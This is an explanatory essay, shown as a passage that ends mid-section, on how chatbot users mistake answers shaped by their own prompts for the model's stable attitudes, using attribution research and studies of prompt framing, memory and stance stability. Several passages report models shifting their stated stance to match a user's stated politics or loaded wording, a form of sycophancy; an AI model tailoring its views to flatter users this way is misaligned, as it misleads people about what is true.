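# How people read stable attitudes into chatbot answers that their own prompts shaped

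## What it takes to infer an attitude from an answer

People often draw conclusions about a chatbot from what it writes. For example, a tenant whose city is debating rent control types "Explain why rent control harms tenants." The chatbot answers that owners convert flats into condominiums, builders put up fewer new flats, tenants stay in homes that no longer suit them, and newcomers pay more for whatever is left. She then tells a friend that the chatbot is against rent control.

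The chatbot's four paragraphs are poor evidence of its attitude to rent control, because the tenant's own prompt asked for only one side of the argument. A chatbot with the opposite leaning, or with none, would probably have written much the same thing. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied the same mistake in judgments of people, where an observer infers a lasting attitude from words that the circumstances were enough to produce. The tenant may still be right, because language models do have lasting tendencies, and this one might lean against rent control whoever asks and however they ask.

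### From prompt to answer

A chatbot is a program built around a large language model, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, first by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and then by rewarding the kinds of answers the developer wants. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

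When the user sends a message, the program assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the chatbot or from a user who has written their own. The earlier messages and replies come next, followed by the new message. ("Prompt" on its own means everything the user types that the model answers, including earlier messages.) The model takes this text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this several hundred times to produce an answer.

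Suppose the reply so far is "Rent control tends to". Under the tenant's prompt, the model might give "reduce" a 40% probability of coming next and "protect" 1% (both figures are invented). If she had asked why rent control helps tenants, the same model could have roughly reversed those probabilities. A complaint about her landlord six messages earlier could also shift them, because it is still part of the text the model processes. The program picks each word at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt could have given the tenant a different answer in a new conversation.

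She probably did not see the system prompt either. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company puts one at the start of every conversation in the web and mobile apps for its chatbot, Claude, to supply facts such as the date and to encourage certain behaviours. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes these prompts, including old versions, but not the ones for its tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A user of the app can therefore look up the instructions, but can't see them in the answer itself.

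One published prompt covers the tenant's request almost exactly. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to treat a request to explain or argue for a policy position as a request for the strongest case its supporters could offer, "not for Claude's own view", even where Claude strongly disagrees. It also instructs the model to end such an answer with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence, even for positions it agrees with. If the tenant was using the app with this prompt, the instructions can explain both the case against rent control and the opposing points at the end, without any assumption about what the chatbot thinks.

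### Disposition and situation

The terms for this problem come from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how ordinary people explain behaviour. A disposition is a lasting attitude, trait or tendency that appears across many situations. A situational constraint is anything outside the speaker that makes a particular statement likely, such as an order from a superior or a leading question. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) compare inferring a disposition to explaining why a balloon rose, which requires accounting for the wind before deciding whether the balloon contains helium.

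The psychologist Harold Kelley called this kind of subtraction the discounting principle, under which a cause deserves less weight when another sufficient cause is present. If a senator defends abortion rights to an audience that favours them, the audience is enough to explain the speech, so the speech is weak evidence of the senator's convictions. Psychologists disagree about how much less weight the cause deserves. Gilbert and Malone argue that observers should not use a disposition to explain what the situation has already explained. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, point out that Kelley did not expect one cause to cancel the other completely in every case.

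People show correspondence bias when they discount too little, inferring a disposition from behaviour that the situation is enough to explain. Many authors call this the fundamental attribution error. Others reserve that phrase, which Lee Ross introduced in 1977, for the tendency to underestimate the power of situations. Gilbert and Malone count that tendency as one of four causes of the bias.

The distinction between person and situation applies rather well to a language model, perhaps better than it does to people. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a disposition of the model has to come from them. The text above the answer changes, and it includes the tenant's wording and the company's instructions.

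### The Castro essays

Much of the research on correspondence bias goes back to an experiment whose results its designers did not expect. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University an essay on "Castro's Cuba", either for or against Fidel Castro, and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude toward him. The experimenter passed the essay off as another student's answer in a political science exam. Each essay was about 200 words long, with crossings-out and spelling mistakes, and made a few familiar arguments at roughly a C+ level.

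Each booklet also reproduced the exam question, which differed between the two conditions. In the assigned condition, the instructor had asked the author either to defend Castro's Cuba or to criticise it, and the author had complied. In the chosen condition, the author could take either side. After reading, the students marked on seven-point scales how far they thought the author would agree with each of ten statements about Cuba. The totals could run from 10 (extremely hostile to Castro) to 70 (extremely favourable). Such a total is called an attributed attitude, which is the attitude a judge says the speaker really holds.

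| How the author came to take the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author chose | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Instructor assigned | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

Knowing about the assignment cut the difference between the students' ratings of the two authors in half, but 21 points remained, even though each author had only answered the question they were given. If the students had treated an assigned essay as uninformative, the two figures in the bottom row would have been about equal, near the attitude toward Castro they expected of a typical student.

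Jones and Harris had originally set out to test a theory that Jones had published with Keith Davis two years earlier, which held that an observer learns most from a statement that is both free and unexpected. Few American students in the 1960s spoke well of Castro. Jones and Harris therefore predicted that having chosen the side would greatly affect how readers judged the writer of a pro-Castro essay, but hardly affect how they judged the writer of an anti-Castro one. The predicted effect did not reach statistical significance in the first experiment. They were surprised by the bottom row of the results. As Jennings (2010) describes in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay made some allowance for the assignment, but still judged the writer to be more pro-Castro than they would have if they had disregarded the essay.

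Jones and Harris first suspected their procedure, since some students might not have paid attention to the exam question or believed that an instructor would set it. So they ran a second experiment with 97 students, in which the essay became a draft for a college debate and the team's adviser assigned the sides. They also asked the readers how much choice the author had felt. The readers understood that the assigned authors had little choice, but still put the defender of Castro at 41.33 and the critic at 23.74. A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation, by speakers who had received a list of ready-made arguments. On a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against), students put a Northerner who had to argue for segregation at about 60 and one who had to argue against it at about 90.

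Readers disagreed more than the averages show. In the first experiment, the estimates for the assigned pro-Castro author had a variance of about 148, while no other group's exceeded 18. Jones and Harris concluded that some readers had relied on the essay and others had discounted it almost entirely.

Jones and Harris's own explanation for the gap also applies to chatbots. A writer who must defend Castro still decides which arguments to use and how to put them, so a reader may suspect that someone who does this fluently has some sympathy for the cause. Jones and Harris would have expected no gap if the writer had simply read out someone else's speech under strong pressure. The second experiment also included writers who ignored their orders and wrote an even-handed essay. Readers placed those who had balked at attacking Castro at about 40, and those who had balked at defending him at 33. Readers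 were right to draw this distinction, but they could have drawn a stronger one, because someone who departs from an instruction reveals more than someone who follows it.

The tenant's prompt likewise determined which side the model argued and left the rest open. The model's choice of arguments, how forcefully it made them and any unrequested asides could all carry some information about the model, unless the system prompt determined those too.

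### How far one answer should move a judgment

To say that the readers inferred too much, or that the tenant did, one needs a standard for how much is right. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies one. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, writes it out for the essay task in terms of odds. Let A be the hypothesis that the model opposes rent control. Then:

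P(A | answer) / P(not A | answer) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(answer | A) / P(answer | not A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on A after reading the answer. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, the odds before reading it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting such an answer if the model has the attitude, divided by the probability of getting it if the model does not. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the answer should not change the reader's odds.

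In this example, the numbers are invented. The tenant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model opposes rent control, which is odds of 1 to 1. Her leading prompt asks for the case against rent control. A model that opposes rent control would write that case 98% of the time, and a model that does not would write it 95% of the time, because she asked for it. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, so the answer should raise her probability to about 51%.

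Suppose she instead asks, "Is rent control a good policy?" A model that opposes rent control answers against it 80% of the time, and a model that doesn't oppose it does so 20% of the time. If she gets an answer against rent control, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Her even odds that the model opposes rent control should become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The answer could have exactly the same wording as the one she got to her earlier question.

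Repeating the leading prompt adds little evidence. If each fresh conversation counts as independent evidence, the tenant would need about 45 essays in reply to it to shift her estimate as much as one answer to the neutral question. She learns more by trying the opposite prompt. Suppose she asks why rent control helps tenants and gets an equally willing essay. If the probabilities are reversed for this prompt, the ratio for that essay is 0.95 / 0.98. Multiplied by the ratio for the original essay, it gives 1, so her estimate returns to 50%. A reply that disputes the premise of her original prompt would be stronger evidence. On the same figures, a model that opposes rent control gives such a reply 2% of the time and one that does not gives it 5% of the time, so it should lower her estimate from 50% to about 29%.

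How much an answer reveals depends on the ratio, so a high rate of compliance does not by itself make the answer worthless. Jennings derives two conditions under which an assigned essay carries no information about its author's attitude. Whoever assigned the side must have done so without regard to that attitude, and the assignment must have been equally compelling whatever the attitude was. The tenant meets the first condition because she chose her words before she had read anything. A stranger who sees only a screenshot cannot be so sure, since the user may have asked the chatbot to expand on an opinion it had given unprompted earlier. Whether the second condition holds depends on the model, since it fails if the model argues less readily for positions it leans against.

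Human writers often don't meet the second condition. Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which only about two thirds of students complied with an instruction to write in support of a controversial school policy. They calculate that an observer should infer something about a writer's attitude from an assigned essay unless more than about 98% of neutral writers would comply. This makes it harder to treat the Castro results as pure error. The standard therefore allows inferences from constrained speech, as long as their strength matches the evidence.

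Prior odds matter as well. In his own experiment, Forsyth asked 221 students what share of their fellow students favoured seat belts, then had them judge the author of an essay. Those who read an assigned essay in favour of seat belts put the chance that its author favoured them at 66.5%, up from 60% beforehand, which was not a statistically significant rise. They attributed the essay's attitude to its author, but they had mostly believed it already. Those who read an assigned essay against seat belts raised their estimate of the chance that the author opposed them from 26% to 54%.

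The tenant may already have had good grounds, perhaps from published tests of the model, for being 80% confident that the chatbot opposed rent control. If so, the answer to her leading prompt should raise her confidence only slightly. Her conclusion is justified, but the chatbot's four paragraphs contributed almost nothing to it. When an attribution is true, it is easy to assume wrongly that the answer supported it.

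### What it means for a model to have an attitude

All of this assumes that "the model opposes rent control" can be true or false. Applied to a model, "attitude" means a stable pattern of answers. The natural place to look for one is the model's default stance, which is the spread of answers it gives to neutrally worded versions of a question over many fresh conversations. A model opposes rent control if those answers are against it clearly more often than for it, and if this holds when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. Over-attribution means crediting a model with a stronger or steadier attitude than its answers to other prompts justify. The tenant can check for it in an afternoon by asking the question in ten neutral wordings, each in a new conversation.

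Under this definition, "not A" covers both a model that favours rent control and a model with no settled leaning, whose answers follow the prompt. The two-way formula doesn't show this distinction, because the probability in its denominator is an average over both. Someone thinking only of "for" and "against" will tend to forget the model with no settled leaning.

It can also be unclear whether the attitude belongs to the model's weights or to the app. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to programmers who reach Claude through the company's programming interface, so the same weights can behave differently in the two places. Anyone asking about the weights should treat the system prompt as a constraint and discount its effect. A person who only uses the app may care about the app as a whole, and then the company's instructions are part of what she is judging.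 If the app reliably gives both sides, that is a stable tendency of the app, whoever put it there. Both questions are reasonable, but an answer to one may be wrong for the other.

None of this settles whether a model has a mind. A thing can have a disposition without having a mind, as glass does in being brittle. Anthropic leaves the question fairly open in its instructions to Claude, where it refers to the model's "own view" and tells Claude that it need not deny having opinions. Readers who take this language literally and readers who take it figuratively can still run the same ten conversations, count the answers, and agree on whether the chatbot opposes rent control.

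## How much of an answer comes from the prompt and how much from the model

Only the part of an answer that would stay the same under a different prompt can correctly be attributed to the model. Researchers look for that part by changing one thing at a time. Repeating a prompt in new conversations with the same model shows how much its answers vary by chance. Rewording the prompt shows how much the user's wording affects the answers, and giving the same prompt to several models shows how much the models differ.

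The prompt's share of the variation in answers depends on which prompts the researcher compares, so no single percentage holds for all answers. If the researcher asks for the case for rent control in half the prompts and the case against it in the other half, the prompt will account for nearly all the variation, even if the model has a firm leaning. If the prompts are ten mild rewordings of "Is rent control a good policy?", the wording will probably account for much less.

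### Prompts that take a side

In the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined each of 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media captions. Each combination had three versions, one that called the proposal a good idea, one that called it a bad idea, and a "neutral" one that did neither. A separate model then sorted the answers by how far they favoured or opposed the proposal, though human coders had not yet checked its sorting.

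The first two columns of figures in the table give the share of answers that took the side the prompt asked for. Each of the last three gives the number of proposals, out of 107, for which at least half of the answers to the neutral prompts fit the column's heading.

| Model | Argued for, when told "good idea" | Argued against, when told "bad idea" | Neutral prompts: supportive | Neutral prompts: balanced | Neutral prompts: no majority |
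|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 50 | 9 | 48 |

The tenant's prompt belongs with the "bad idea" prompts. Walker and colleagues calculated that an observer can ignore an assigned essay as evidence of the writer's attitude when more than 98% of writers follow the assignment. All six models followed the "bad idea" prompts at close to that rate, but they followed the "good idea" prompts less often. DeepSeek and GPT failed to argue for the proposal in about one answer in six, and those answers are more informative about the models than the ones that followed the prompt.

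*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that models told to support or challenge a statement mostly did so, even where the facts are well established. Without the instruction, the effect was much smaller, though still statistically significant on four topics, including the Second World War.

The neutral prompts come closer to showing a model's default stance, but they can still favor one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that this may reflect how the proposals were worded and chosen. One of their own examples of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is already one side of the debate.

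The five models other than Grok gave similar support to two proposals about gender that pointed in opposite political directions. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act. Someone who read only one set of answers would have called the models progressive in the first case and conservative in the second. Much of that support probably came from the proposal being in the prompt. Grok scored −0.46 on the first proposal and +1.92 on the second, so its answers leaned conservative on both, which is much better evidence of a stance.

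### Loaded words and stated politics

Few users state their side as plainly as the tenant did. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists subtler factors that earlier studies found to change a model's measured politics, including paraphrasing, answer format, label order, the user's identity and the model version.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how the framing of a question affected the answers of ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote pairs of questions on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others opened with opposing premises, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. On a five-point scale of political stance, changing the vocabulary moved the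 answers by an average of 0.74 points, and changing the premise moved them by an average of 1.14. The effect of changing the premise is harder to interpret, because a model may simply be agreeing with what the question says.

Vocabulary alone changed which side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs in multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. All three received the same wordings, so the difference comes from the models or the services that run them. A tendency to go along with the user's vocabulary is itself a disposition, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues argue that audits should measure it alongside a model's baseline stance.

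In another part of the experiment, the question stayed the same but the short biography of the user that came before it varied. Answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. So when a person mentions her politics and then asks for the chatbot's opinion, what she said partly shapes the answer, whether or not this is sycophancy.

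### The order of the options

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) found an early, extreme case of prompt sensitivity. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, they ran psychology surveys about 1,000 times each on a version of GPT-3.5. On a question about its political position, the model picked a conservative label in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it picked a liberal label in 99.3%.

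Anyone who had asked only the first version would have seen the same answer in almost every run. Repeating a prompt averages out chance, but it doesn't reduce the prompt's influence. But on most of the other questions where GPT-3.5 was nearly unanimous, the answer stayed the same when Park and colleagues reordered the options. The runs in which GPT-3.5 called itself liberal and those in which it called itself conservative also gave similar answers about what matters morally, and both sets leaned right.

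Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of answer options. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, found that reversing the options hardly changed average scores. Scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice questions and 0.73 for open ones. Averages can stay the same while individual answers change, so the stable average is weaker evidence about any one question. The order of evidence can also affect answers. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports higher ratings of a defendant's guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o but still present.

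### Earlier turns and the Putin essays

Earlier messages in a conversation can also change an answer substantially. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's positions on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it processed texts from the opposing side.

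Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In research on it, people who agree to argue for something they oppose often move toward it afterwards. They typically move little if someone ordered them to argue for it, since the order explains their behaviour. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used a method from this research to test whether GPT-4o would show the same pattern.

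In the main study, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 900 conversations, either supporting Vladimir Putin, opposing him, or explaining the normal distribution. The researchers specified which essay to write in half the conversations. In the rest, they told the model to choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task, asked for the model's "true perceptions" of Putin, and had it rate him on four seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, where higher means more favourable.

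| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that a chatbot rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher, after choosing to write a favourable essay about him than after choosing to write a hostile one. It also reports that the result held with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

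Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift could be what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. But they argue that this effect would not explain the difference between the two columns, because an apparent choice should not matter if the model only continued in the tone of its essay. They also had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality did not account for the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, but deny that this shows consciousness.

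Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first, smaller study, but in some conversations the user pasted in the essay instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings still shifted toward the essay, whether the researchers used the chat interface, the programming interface or a single block of text with labels showing who had written each part. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to text in its context, regardless of who had written it.

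The experiment by Cummins et al. undermines the claim that writing the essay was what mattered, but it doesn't test the effect of choice. On choice, they rely on the general point that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output. This is a fair point, since "choose freely" and "write this" are different prompts. A direct test would compare the effect of switching between them with the effect of rewordings of similar size that are unrelated to choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate the critique.

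For a user, the left-hand column of ratings matters more than this dispute. The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 standard deviations when the prompt dictated which one to write and 2.32 when it offered an apparent choice, so about three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice. The gap also appeared after an explicit instruction to ignore the essay. A user who has spent half an hour drafting a case against rent control with a chatbot can't remove the draft's influence by asking what the chatbot really thinks, and would do better to ask in a new conversation.

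### Saved memory and custom instructions

Even a new ChatGPT conversation can include information about the user, because ChatGPT can save details from earlier chats and users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested both features with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They invented two users, one with views typical of Republican voters and one with views typical of Democratic voters. Each user's profile gave four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity programmes, without naming a party. A third user had no stored opinions. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a fresh chat.

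When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and cutting regulation to the user whose custom instructions contained the Republican opinions, and clean energy and automatic voter registration to the user with the Democratic ones. None of the four stored opinions mentions borders or energy. Answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

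Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared the "neutral" answers with each user's by dividing the number of distinct words two answers shared by the total number of distinct words across the two. With custom instructions, the neutral answers' average score over the questions was 0.32 against the Democratic user's answers and 0.26 against the Republican user's. With memory, the averages were 0.31 and 0.25. The researchers take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left.

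The evidence for that is rather thin. Shared words are a crude measure of shared opinions, and most questions got only one answer per condition. The Republican user's two sets of answers overlapped by just 0.23, less than either overlapped with the neutral set, so much of the variation must come from chance or from how each feature works. A second set of neutral answers would have shown how similar the answers from two blank accounts are. The study has stronger evidence that stored opinions can affect answers on other subjects, where a user is unlikely to look for their influence.

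### What stays the same

Most of these experiments tried to change the models' answers, but many answers did not change. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped the loaded vocabulary in their prompts, the side taken did not reverse in about 83% of pairs for the open-weight models and 96% for the closed ones. Answers to repeated multiple-choice prompts were even more consistent, and nine of the ten models gave contradictory answers on fewer than 9% of items across five runs.

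Rewordings that carry no political signal tend to change answers less. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions, then reordered clauses or swapped synonyms in the request. Smaller models sometimes flipped individual votes. The larger ones, which were already old models such as GPT-4o-mini, rarely did, and every model's overall political position stayed stable. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) similarly found that larger models were more robust to paraphrase, though none were immune.

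The most detailed recent evidence on repeated runs comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which tested ordinary chat apps. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave the same two prompts twice a day to five chatbot setups: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. In one prompt, Vasilyev asked for a score from −5 to +5 for the long-term effect on Americans of each of 40 actions by presidents from Obama to Trump's second term. The other was a request to score 15 imaginary reforms. Every run used a new temporary chat, and the month produced 16,500 judgments.

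The scores varied little across the five setups and thirty days. For a typical action, 94% of the 300 scores lay within a point of the median. Two setups asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action did good or harm in only 4.3% of cases. All five setups ranked the four administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

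Vasilyev's design also allows a rough comparison of where the remaining variation came from:

| What changed between two answers | Typical difference in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same chatbot, same day, identical prompt) | 0.27 to 0.55 points |
| The day, and with it the order of the items | a further 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Another 24 days (Mistral excepted) | a further 0.06 to 0.14 |
| The model (same day, same prompt) | 0.67 to 0.88 in total |

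So for these judgments, the choice of model mattered more than chance, the order of the items or the passing of a month. But Vasilyev used one wording throughout and did not test whether naming the administration behind each action affected its score. The judgments were stable under repetition and reordering, but the study does not show how a loaded question would affect them. Agreement between chatbots also does not prove that they are accurate, since models with similar training data may share the same errors.

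Answers also varied over the month for reasons other than the user's wording or a lasting trait of the model. On 27 September Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The scores became milder, the stated confidence fell by about a point out of five, and the comments grew three to four times longer. On five days in mid-September both settings of Claude Opus 5 gave far more scores of zero than usual, then returned to normal, although the system prompt that Anthropic publishes did not change. In pilot studies by Lehr and colleagues, ChatGPT's ratings of Putin also varied with the day and the account. A user who compares answers from different days may therefore be comparing different systems.

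### Questions on which users can infer a stance

Users can draw the safest conclusions from a chatbot's answer when they ask it to judge a specific, well-documented act against a stated standard and don't hint at the answer they hope for. In Vasilyev's data, 95% of the scores for presidential actions fell on the same side as the median for that action, so even one answer is decent evidence of how such a chatbot will judge that act when someone asks in the same way. A low score for one tariff is evidence that the chatbot rates that tariff as harmful, but weak evidence of its view of trade in general.

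For a few acts, the answers did not even agree on whether the score should be positive or negative. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5, and 54% of answers gave the expansion of parole and asylum admissions a positive score while 29% gave it a negative one. One answer on either subject is therefore very little evidence of chatbots' views of it.

Comparisons between chatbots are also fairly safe, because the same prompt influences both. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked about requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other five models −0.03. The proposal's wording may have raised every score, but it can't easily explain the gap. Claims about a model's general leaning need many questions, because a pattern across dozens of answers can hold even when single answers flip. Sometimes the stable trait is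 even-handedness. GPT Chat Latest mostly gave balanced text on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals.

The most useful check on a policy question like the tenant's is to ask about the opposite proposal as well. With memory and custom instructions switched off, she could ask in one set of fresh chats whether her city should introduce rent control, and in another set whether a city that has rent control should repeal it. If the chatbot mostly opposes the first proposal and supports the second, she has good reason to tell her friend that it is against rent control. If it supports both, it tends to favour whatever proposal she presents.

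## Experiments in which the questioner shaped the other person's answers

In the Castro experiments, an instructor or a team adviser decided which side the writer would take, and the reader only heard about it, whereas the tenant wrote the instruction herself. This might make her less likely to read a stable attitude into the chatbot's answer, since she already knows it was following her instruction.

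Psychologists use the term "perceiver-induced constraint" for a situational constraint created by the same person who then judges the speaker. Among studies of people, experiments on these constraints come closest to prompting a chatbot. They suggest that people can fail to allow for a constraint even when they imposed it themselves.

### Choosing the other person's words

Gilbert and Jones (1986) studied the simplest version in *Perceiver-Induced Constraint*. Participants asked another person political questions and signalled which of two prepared answers, one liberal and one conservative, that person should read aloud. When they then estimated the person's real views, they judged someone who had read liberal answers to be more liberal than someone who had read conservative ones, even though they had signalled for those answers themselves.

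A sound estimate of the speaker's politics would barely have moved, because liberals and conservatives would both read whichever answer the participant signalled for, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Unlike the writers of the Castro essays, the speaker had not picked the arguments, so this is close to the case in which Jones and Harris had expected no gap.

Gilbert and Malone mention this kind of constraint when they discuss cases where ignoring the situation does little harm. Their main example is the night manager of an inner-city convenience store, whose job might make anyone distrustful. A customer who decides that the manager is a distrustful person has made a logical error, but he will still predict the manager's behaviour very well because he never meets the manager anywhere else. The same can hold when the judge is the constraint, because the judge is present at every meeting.

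This defence works for the tenant as long as she keeps her conclusion to herself. If she usually asks chatbots for the case against housing regulation, her conclusion that "this chatbot is against housing regulation" will predict its future answers to her fairly well. The defence fails if she tells a friend, who will word his questions differently, or if she later asks the chatbot for a neutral summary and reads it as the work of an opponent of rent control.

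### Helping someone and then rating their ability

A questioner can also affect how able the other person appears. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues arbitrarily assigned students to be quizmasters or contestants in a mock game show. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, and the contestants missed most of them. Observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter, giving too little weight to the advantage of choosing the subjects.

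In Aronson and Jones (1992), *Inferring abilities after influencing performance*, each judge offered clues to help someone solve anagrams. Aronson and Jones encouraged half the judges to raise the solver's score and the other half to improve the solver's ability. They also controlled the results so that some solvers started well and got worse while others started badly and got better, with the same total number of successes.

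Participants who were trying to raise the score thought the solver who started well was more intelligent, which is the usual finding in such studies because first impressions of ability tend to stick. Those who were trying to improve the solver's ability thought the solver who finished well was more intelligent. In a second experiment, observers received the same goals and saw the same results but gave no clues. They all favoured the solver who started well, whichever goal they had, so the goal changed judgments only among people who gave clues.

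Aronson and Jones suggest that participants who cared about the score watched whether each clue produced a correct answer, while those who cared about ability looked for a longer-term benefit from their help. The helper's aim affected what the same set of successes seemed to show about the solver. But the study compared two patterns of success, so it does not measure how much credit the helpers deserved.

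Similarly, if a user spends an afternoon refining her prompts and the answers improve, she may conclude that the chatbot is learning, when her own prompts caused the improvement.

People can also give their help too much credit. Gilbert and Malone call a constraint superfluous when it pushes someone to do what they would have done anyway. In a 1993 study they cite, Gilbert and Silvera gave people help with an anagram test on which they would have scored perfectly without it. Observers who made allowance for the help wrongly concluded that the solvers lacked ability. Observers distracted by another task made less allowance for it and so judged the solvers more accurately. A user who writes a page of careful instructions could likewise give them too much credit if the model would have done the task equally well after one line. The user can check by trying the one line in a new conversation.

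### Leading questions and the answers they get

Most users ask a chatbot questions with an assumption built in, rather than telling it exactly what to say. The tenant's prompt, for example, assumed that rent control harms tenants. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested how such questions affect what listeners think of the person who answers.

Swann and colleagues expected two effects. The first is that listeners treat the question as evidence. If a judge asks Maxwell why he assaulted his teacher, most people who overhear it will conclude that he did. Swann and colleagues call this conjectural evidence and trace it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people should only say things for which they have evidence. The second effect comes from the answer. Most people have been outgoing on some occasions and shy on others, so a cooperative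 person can usually find a true story to fit whichever trait the question asks about.

For the recordings, one female student interviewed another over an intercom. The interviewer asked six questions that probed for extroversion, such as what the other woman would do to liven up a party, and six that probed for introversion, such as asking her to describe a time when she had felt left out of a group. The respondent could answer freely but could not repeat or rephrase the question. Four pairs of students did this, which gave Swann and colleagues two recordings of each respondent, one for each set of questions.

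They then asked 155 male students to rate a respondent on ten seven-point scales, with higher numbers meaning more extroverted. A control group of 34 had only a few background details, such as her hometown and major, and gave an average rating of 4.40. The others heard the questions, the answers or both.

| What the observers heard | Introvert questions | Extrovert questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
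| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 | 1.21 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 | 1.98 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 | 1.59 |

The analysis found no reliable effect of which part the observers heard, although the three differences look unequal. In every group, observers saw the respondent as the kind of person the interviewer had asked about.

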